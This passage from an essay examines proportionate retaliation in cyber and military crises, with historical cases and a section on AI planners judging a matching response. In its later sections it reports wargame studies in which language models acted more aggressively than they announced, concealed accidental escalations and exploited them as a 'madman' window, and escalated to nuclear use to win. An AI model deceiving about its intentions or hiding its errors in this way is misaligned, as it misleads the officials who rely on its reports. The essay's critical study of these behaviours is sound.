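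These measures target the people France blames and are not meant to equal the damage. An officer in Tehran with no European bank account may lose very little from an asset freeze. Barrot also promised whatever measures France judged "proportionate and necessary", including some it would not discuss publicly, and raised the possibility of a cyber response, according to Irish (2026), in *France summons Iran envoy over supermarket fridge hack, warns of response*.

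The delay makes any further response harder to interpret. In early November, before France had named a culprit, hackers tried to overheat refrigerators at French blood banks and struck supermarkets in at least ten other European countries. Investigators had not established whether the same group was responsible. If an Iranian network fails this winter, officials in Tehran might connect it with the supermarkets, the blood banks, the other countries' losses or the war in the Gulf. Each explanation would give them a different idea of how large an injury France was answering and whether it had finished retaliating.

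### When the first attack is secret

People can't recognise a response to an attack they have never heard of. Healey and Singh (2025), in *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, point out that most states classify their cyber operations, so an apparent shock attack may be a proportional response to something only a few cleared officials know about.

The Gulf of Tonkin had this problem too. On the night of 30 July 1964, South Vietnamese commandos in a secret American programme attacked two North Vietnamese islands. When Johnson's advisers met on 4 August to discuss the supposed second attack, John McCone, the director of the CIA, said the North Vietnamese were reacting defensively to those raids. The American public knew nothing about the raids and saw an unprovoked attack on a ship in international waters. Schelling was judging how well the American response fitted a provocation that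 Hanoi may have regarded as a response to the raids.

Cyber operations make such confusion more likely. In April 2012, malware wiped computers at Iran's oil ministry, and nobody claimed responsibility. That August, malware wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and American officials blamed Iran. The two attacks look like a close match in target and effect. But if Iran meant the second as an answer to the first, it never said so, and Aramco employees had no reason to connect the two.

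Healey and Singh add that detecting an attack, tracing it and deciding what to do all take time, so a government may suffer retaliation for something it did long ago and never considered escalatory. Rivals also often have few direct channels for explaining themselves.

A state that has suffered a secret attack can reveal it before responding. This makes the response easier to understand, but it may expose how the state detected the intrusion. Disclosure can also put the attacker's leaders under public pressure to hit back. A private message avoids that pressure, though the other side has to believe it, and the officials who receive it may not know what their own hackers have done.

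Silence sometimes works better. In 2007 Israel bombed a nearly finished nuclear reactor in Syria and did not officially admit it until 2018. Syria denied having had a reactor, so its government could let the matter drop without appearing to give way. Israel's unclaimed strike near Isfahan in April 2024 gave Iran a similar opportunity. Both governments knew who had attacked them, and the secrecy mainly kept their publics from demanding a reply. This differs from secrecy that leaves the opposing government unsure who attacked it.

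Britain has chosen something in between. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan confirmed that its National Cyber Force conducts offensive operations. He said Russia, China, Iran and North Korea needed to understand that their own operations would have consequences, but declined to identify any British operation, according to Matthews. That might deter those countries in a general way, but it doesn't help their officials decide whether a particular failure is a British response, or what prompted it.

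### Naming the measure, giving warning and closing the matter

A government that wants the other side to understand its response can say which act it is answering and by what measure the two are equal. It can also warn the target beforehand and announce afterwards that it has finished. The table compares seven responses, including whether each killed anyone.

| Response | Warning beforehand | Declared limited or finished | Deaths reported | What the other side did next |
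|---|---|---|---|---|
| American raids on North Vietnam, 1964 | No deliberate warning | Yes, limited | Yes | Sent regular units south within months |
| American sanctions on Russia, 2016 | In general terms | No, promised more | None | Nothing at first, then cut American staff in 2017 |
| Israeli strike on the Hamas hackers' building, 2019 | Yes, to clear the building | Yes, the unit's headquarters was gone | None | Agreed to a truce the next day |
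| Iranian missiles at bases in Iraq, 2020 | Yes | Yes, finished | None from the missiles | No military response |
| Iranian attack on Israel, 2024 | Intentions known in advance | Yes, finished | None | Small, unclaimed strike |
| Indian strikes on Pakistan, 2025 | No, contact came only after they began | Yes, limited | Yes | Fought for three more days |
| Iranian missiles at Al Udeid, 2025 | Yes | Signalled a wish to stop | None | Ceasefire the same day |

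The measure used to match a response works best when the other side can check it. Iran's missile count and Russia's staff ceiling were simple numbers that needed no conversion between domains, since they compared missiles with bombs and diplomats with diplomats. A state that answers a hack with sanctions has no such number, but it can still say which hack it is answering and, unlike the Obama administration, keep other grievances out of the announcement.

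Warnings save lives, but they greatly reduce the military effect of the response and can make it look feeble. They suit a state that mainly wants to be seen to respond. They are much harder to give in cyberspace, where a defender who knows what is coming may be able to block it.

A state can easily declare the matter closed, so its opponent may not believe it. Iran's 2024 declaration came with a threat of a tougher response if Israel retaliated. The threat gave Israel a reason to stop, but it also risked making any later Iranian restraint look like weakness. A declaration is more credible when the state visibly stops, though the pause may not last. The United States stopped after its August 1964 raids on North Vietnam but was bombing it again early the next year.

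Whether a response killed anyone explains the outcomes at least as well as anything the governments said. More fighting followed both responses that killed people, while the five that killed nobody initially drew a small response or none. Iran's warnings may have helped only because they kept people away from the targets, and the accompanying statements may have added nothing. Governments are also more likely to warn and explain when they already want the exchange to end, and their opponents may notice this even without the statements.

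These seven cases are famous, and most are included because officials made a public claim about proportion. They leave out secret exchanges and clumsy, unexplained responses that nobody answered, so they can't be used to estimate a success rate. The verdict on a single case also depends on when one looks. The Al Udeid strike was a success by the evening of 23 June 2025, but looked much less like one by the following March.

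To separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of low casualties, researchers would need to compare responses that did the same damage, some with an explanation and some without. There are probably few such pairs in history. War game designers could create them by giving every team the same losses and varying only what the attacker announced.

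## Having an AI system judge the matching response

Military staffs already use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 Washington Post report that Anthropic's model Claude was central to the American campaign in Iran. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model can still shape the assessments and options those humans see. Most likely, then, a planning system will propose a response and a person will approve it.

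### Writing the order

An order to "respond proportionately" gives an AI planner very little guidance. Somebody has to write down the measure, the exchange rate between domains, the upper limit, the thresholds and who approves the result. Human staff share enough habits to leave some of this unsaid. A model will answer even when the order omits these things, but its answer may rest on assumptions that nobody in the ministry holds.

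In the case of the hacked port, suppose the ministry tells its planner to find a response that costs the attacker $300 million. All four of these responses (with invented prices) would qualify:

| Response | Damage | What the dollar figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the attacker's state assets | $300 million | People may resent a seizure more than an equal loss of aid |
| Hack the attacker's port | $300 million on average | The hack will do either nothing or $600 million |
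| Bomb six coastal radar stations | $300 million | The crews, and the first bombs of the dispute |
| Bomb one missile-warning radar | $300 million | The attacker could no longer see a nuclear strike coming |

A planner that only minimises the gap between damage suffered and damage done would not rank the first response above the last. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that a state that blinds its adversary may trigger a "dead hand", a fast automated system of the kind the Soviet Union developed to launch nuclear weapons. Counting deaths as well as damage would account for the radar crews but not for this danger, because a jammer can blind a warning radar without hurting anyone. The legal limits would probably rule out both bombing options, but only if the order requires the planner to apply them or to send its options to a lawyer.

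Mistakes in the exchange rate are harder to spot. In the port example, the injured state counted two radar stations as equal to $100 million of closure, and the hackers' government counted one. If the ministry enters "two", the planner recommends six stations and shows a precise calculation, although the contested number came from only one side. A range of one to two would reflect the disagreement better, but a planner with orders to find the strongest proportionate response would then pick six every time. The planner should instead report both answers, three stations and six, and flag any response that counts as proportionate only at one end of the range.

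An upper limit on retaliation should specify the period it covers and whether it applies to expected or worst-case damage. A cap of $300 million on each response would allow three responses in a week that total $900 million, or one response from each of three departments that plan separately. If the cap applies to expected damage, it also allows the hack in the table, which has a 50% chance of doing $600 million of damage. A cap on worst-case damage would rule out that hack and most other cyber operations whose spread is hard to predict.

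Thresholds shouldn't be part of a response's score. If bombing foreign soil merely adds a $50 million penalty, the planner will still choose to bomb whenever bombing scores more than $50 million better on everything else. A flat prohibition prevents this, but only for thresholds that somebody remembered to list. NATO's planners in Bosnia probably wouldn't have listed the first use of a Tomahawk. Schelling's point about differences in kind suggests a simple safeguard. The planner could stop and ask whenever a response involves a weapon, place or type of target that is new to the dispute.

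The person who approves the response needs to see more than the planner's preferred option. President Trump learned the casualty estimate for the planned 2019 strike on Iran because he asked for it, and a planner measuring harm only in dollars might not have had one ready. If the planner offers three air strikes of different sizes, the approver can only choose how many stations to bomb. Whoever set the measure months earlier may have unintentionally excluded sanctions.

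### How people respond to threats in different domains

Human players offer an indirect baseline. In Tantalus, a three-player wargame described by Sandia Lab News (2024), each player leads an invented country and tries to build up its mining, infrastructure and manufacturing while fending off the other two. In each of the game's 12 to 18 rounds, players plan an action, exchange threats, can revise their plans, and then act. They can use conventional, cyber or nuclear force, or spy on each other. The revision phase lets researchers see when a player drops a planned attack after a threat.

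Across 394 games and 1,090 players, Booth and Reddie found that threats were as likely to deter a planned cyberattack as a planned conventional one. Yet players made far fewer threats when they faced a possible cyberattack, as if they had accepted that they would be hacked. Threats to retaliate in cyberspace also changed fewer plans than nuclear threats did.

The first result suggests that the domain of an attack makes little difference to whether a threat can deter it. The comparison of punishments is harder to interpret, because a nuclear strike differs from a hack in damage as well as domain. Researchers would need to compare threats of equal damage in different domains to separate the effect of domain from the effect of damage.

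*Wargames as Data* (2023), a paper on wargaming methods, describes research into when players make threats matched to a particular domain. That is closer to the question of matching than whether a threat works. A player who answers a planned hack with a threat of air strikes shows roughly what they treat as equivalent across the two domains, whereas a threat may deter because it is far out of proportion to the attack.

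### Three models in a nuclear crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once. One country had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army.

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, so a model could see its opponent's actions from earlier turns but not the current one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions, border clashes and ground offensives to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each option a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only descriptions, without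 the numbers or an explicit ranking.

The list contained no cyber operations, but it put diplomacy, trade, land war and nuclear weapons on a single scale, so the hidden numbers determined how actions in one domain compared with actions in another. Some of these numbers are debatable. Comprehensive sanctions scored 30, while ground advances with sustained bombardment scored 70. Payne counted an action as matching the announcement if the two were within 50 points of each other, so a ground advance with sustained bombardment would match an announcement of comprehensive sanctions.

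By that test, GPT-5.2 did what it had announced 75 per cent of the time, Claude 72 per cent and Gemini 50 per cent. These rates compare a model's action with its own announcement, not with the opponent's last move. Payne doesn't report how often one side's action equalled the other's, so the only evidence on matching is the overall results and the models' explanations.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2 against itself, a game that lasted 40 turns without either side going further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices.

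The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions, most of which stopped short of actual use. After tactical use or worse, the rate was 18 per cent in Payne's main text and 14 per cent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix. Payne says that crossing a nuclear threshold typically brought counter-escalation, but does not report how many opponents climbed higher and how many stayed level. The figures therefore show that the models rarely backed down, but they don't measure how often the models matched.

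The models' explanations give a better idea of how they judged a reply. In one game, Gemini answered what it called "nuclear theater" with a nuclear demonstration of its own. In another, after the opponent carried out a demonstration (250 on Payne's scale), Gemini argued that anything less than a direct nuclear threat (350) would show that the opponent's brinkmanship was working. Claude once justified moving tactical weapons forward (175) by saying that this "matches their demonstration level". If Claude meant the option called a nuclear demonstration, its move was lower on the scale than the one it claimed to match.

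In the most alarming example, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes on the last turn of a game and called them "a controlled but decisive matching move". On the turn before, it had launched only a conventional offensive. Its explanation shows that the strikes were meant to match the expanded nuclear attack it predicted Gemini was likely to make. That attack was only a forecast, and GPT-5.2's forecasts missed by an average of 97 points. An official who reads the word "matching" in a planner's explanation should ask what the response is supposed to match.

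Claude's announcements would have created a separate problem. Its low-level actions matched its announcements 84 per cent of the time, but 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level actions were more aggressive than announced. A government that followed such a planner might choose a response of the right size and still mislead its opponent about where it meant to stop.

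### Accidents that only one side knew about

Payne also introduced random accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of raising it by one to three steps. Only the side whose action was raised learned that it was an accident. Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. In the game with GPT-5.2's "matching move", an accident turned the tactical strikes into all-out nuclear war.

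The prompts invited the models to consider telling the opponent about an accident, but no model said that an action had been unintended. Some planned to exploit the confusion instead. GPT-5.2 described one of its accidents as a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now think it willing to escalate unpredictably.

When one side had an accident, the other attributed it to its opponent's character. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the human tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and overlook their circumstances. That label is a little harsh, since the other side saw no sign of an accident and these models often deliberately went further than they had announced.

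The side that knew about the mistake didn't disclose it, which is more worrying. Contrite tit-for-tat only works if a player knows that it made a mistake, and Payne's models had that information. Their opponents might not have believed a confession, though, after so much deception on other turns.

### The models or the game

Under Payne's rules, the models had little reason to match. After each turn, territory shifted towards the side that had taken the more escalatory action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A big enough lead won the game. When the actions were equal, territory stayed about the same, so a side that was behind would stay behind if it matched every move.

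In games with no deadline, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons about one time in six and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. In one of those games, it was behind on the final turn of a contest for mineral deposits and wrote that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". But the scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways. In one, both sides were told that survival required decisive nuclear action, so the change in behavior can't be attributed to the deadline alone.

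A smaller experiment suggests that the aim an AI is given matters a great deal. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own agendas, and again when the researchers gave one country new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then gave that country the explicit objective of resolving the dispute on its own terms, nuclear weapons were used.

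League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list, which could explain some of the difference from Payne's results. Still, their results suggest that a planner with orders both to match the attack and to win the dispute may treat winning as the real task. If the ministry only wants the hacking to stop, it should write that down too.

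Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, suggest that models may escalate because of the text they were trained on. Published work on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat or ending a war. In public, governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they express more of their doubts in private. This plausibly explains why a model might see a concession as weakness, but GPT-5.2 played a peaceful game against itself, which shows that training on this material doesn't make escalation inevitable. Panda and Reddie also caution that games between models are evidence about models, not about how human leaders would behave.

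Other AI simulations have escalated less. In those described in RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common outcomes were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Even in Payne's games, only one model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and only once.

A 2021 study found nuclear use more likely in wargames with heavy computer automation, according to a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI. In 2024 Rivera and colleagues reported that most of the language models they tested escalated in simulated conflicts, often suddenly. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both 2024 studies used much older models, and developers have since replaced Payne's three models as well. The newer models may escalate more or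 less readily, so a ministry would have to test the one it uses.

### The same question, five times

An AI planner that answers the same question differently each time would be hard to rely on, even if each answer looked reasonable. Jensen and colleagues tested models for this inconsistency with 151 scenarios on nuclear policy, half of them about escalation. They varied the wording and the country the model was advising, then gave every version to eight models five times, which produced about 380,000 responses.

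For escalation, the models chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others. On 11 per cent, its answers included both no escalation and a nuclear option.

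These runs used a setting that allows some randomness, and the options appeared in a different order each time. A ministry could reduce the randomness to get the same answer more often, but that would hide the uncertainty without improving the answer. Consistent answers are also not necessarily cautious. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often, though in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

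The country being advised affected the recommendations more than the wording of the scenario did. Across the eight models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model was advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it was advising the United States in an otherwise identical situation. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues don't call the difference a bias, because some countries do have doctrines that threaten early nuclear use. But it still matters for matching, because two governments could describe the same injury to the same model and be advised to make responses of different sizes.

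The researchers also reran a sample of prompts with "none of the above" as an extra option. The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics, they mostly used it to combine the listed options or attach conditions, for example diplomacy backed by pressure, with another measure in reserve. Governments often respond this way too, so a planner that has to pick a single option may leave out the part of the response that shows the opponent how to end the exchange.

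This benchmark and Payne's simulation tested related habits, such as how readily a model escalates and whether its answers stay consistent, but not whether it can find an equal response in another domain. A model could do well on both and still misjudge how many radar stations equal a closed port.

### What a planner could do better than people

Consistency is a weaker argument for machine judgement than it first appears, but people are not very consistent themselves. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and the simulated juries in the punitive damages research agreed poorly on dollar amounts. A ministry can also ask a model the same question a hundred times and look at the spread of answers, which it can't do with a president. If the answers range from one station to twenty, the official at least knows that the model's answer is unstable. But League and Dawson point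 out that repeated answers from one model can't reveal a bias they all share, however precise their average becomes. To detect such a bias, the ministry needs different models and some human judgements.

Speed helps mainly with measuring the harm. An AI planner could quickly estimate how much cargo another port had handled, or how many people worked at each radar station. Choosing the response is seldom that urgent. France took four weeks to name the group it blamed for heating its supermarket fridges, and until then a faster planner would have had no one to retaliate against. If both sides answered within the hour and the damage doubled each round, it could grow eightfold before a minister understood the reason for the first attack. A warship under fire may have to defend itself in seconds, but it does so to stop the attack, not to match it.

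The best argument for using an AI planner is that it makes a ministry write down its assumptions, as governments have to in trade arbitration. But much of the benefit comes from writing them down, which officials could do without AI.

The assumptions a model states may not be the ones that produced its answer. Payne acknowledges that some explanations may be rationalisations after the fact, even though the simulation made the models write their assessments before they chose. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 often described its worsening position accurately but still held back. League and Dawson found that in their Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened, which looks more like reciting history than reasoning. A planner might likewise recite a famous precedent for the hacked port and then supply arguments for it.

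It would be safer to do the arithmetic outside the model. A spreadsheet can multiply a loss by an exchange rate, show the result at both ends of the range and reject anything over the cap, and an official can check every step. The model would then do what a spreadsheet can't, such as suggesting responses nobody had considered or pointing out that one of the radar stations also gives warning of missiles, though it may still miss something.

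Before a crisis, the ministry could also test the planner by describing the port closure once from the injured state's point of view and once from that of the hackers' government, asking each time how many radar stations would be a fair response. Suppose the planner answered six for the injured state and three for the hackers' government. The model may imitate the other government poorly, so this would not establish what that government thinks. But the ministry would learn that six stations might look like twice the original attack, while it still had time to choose another response.
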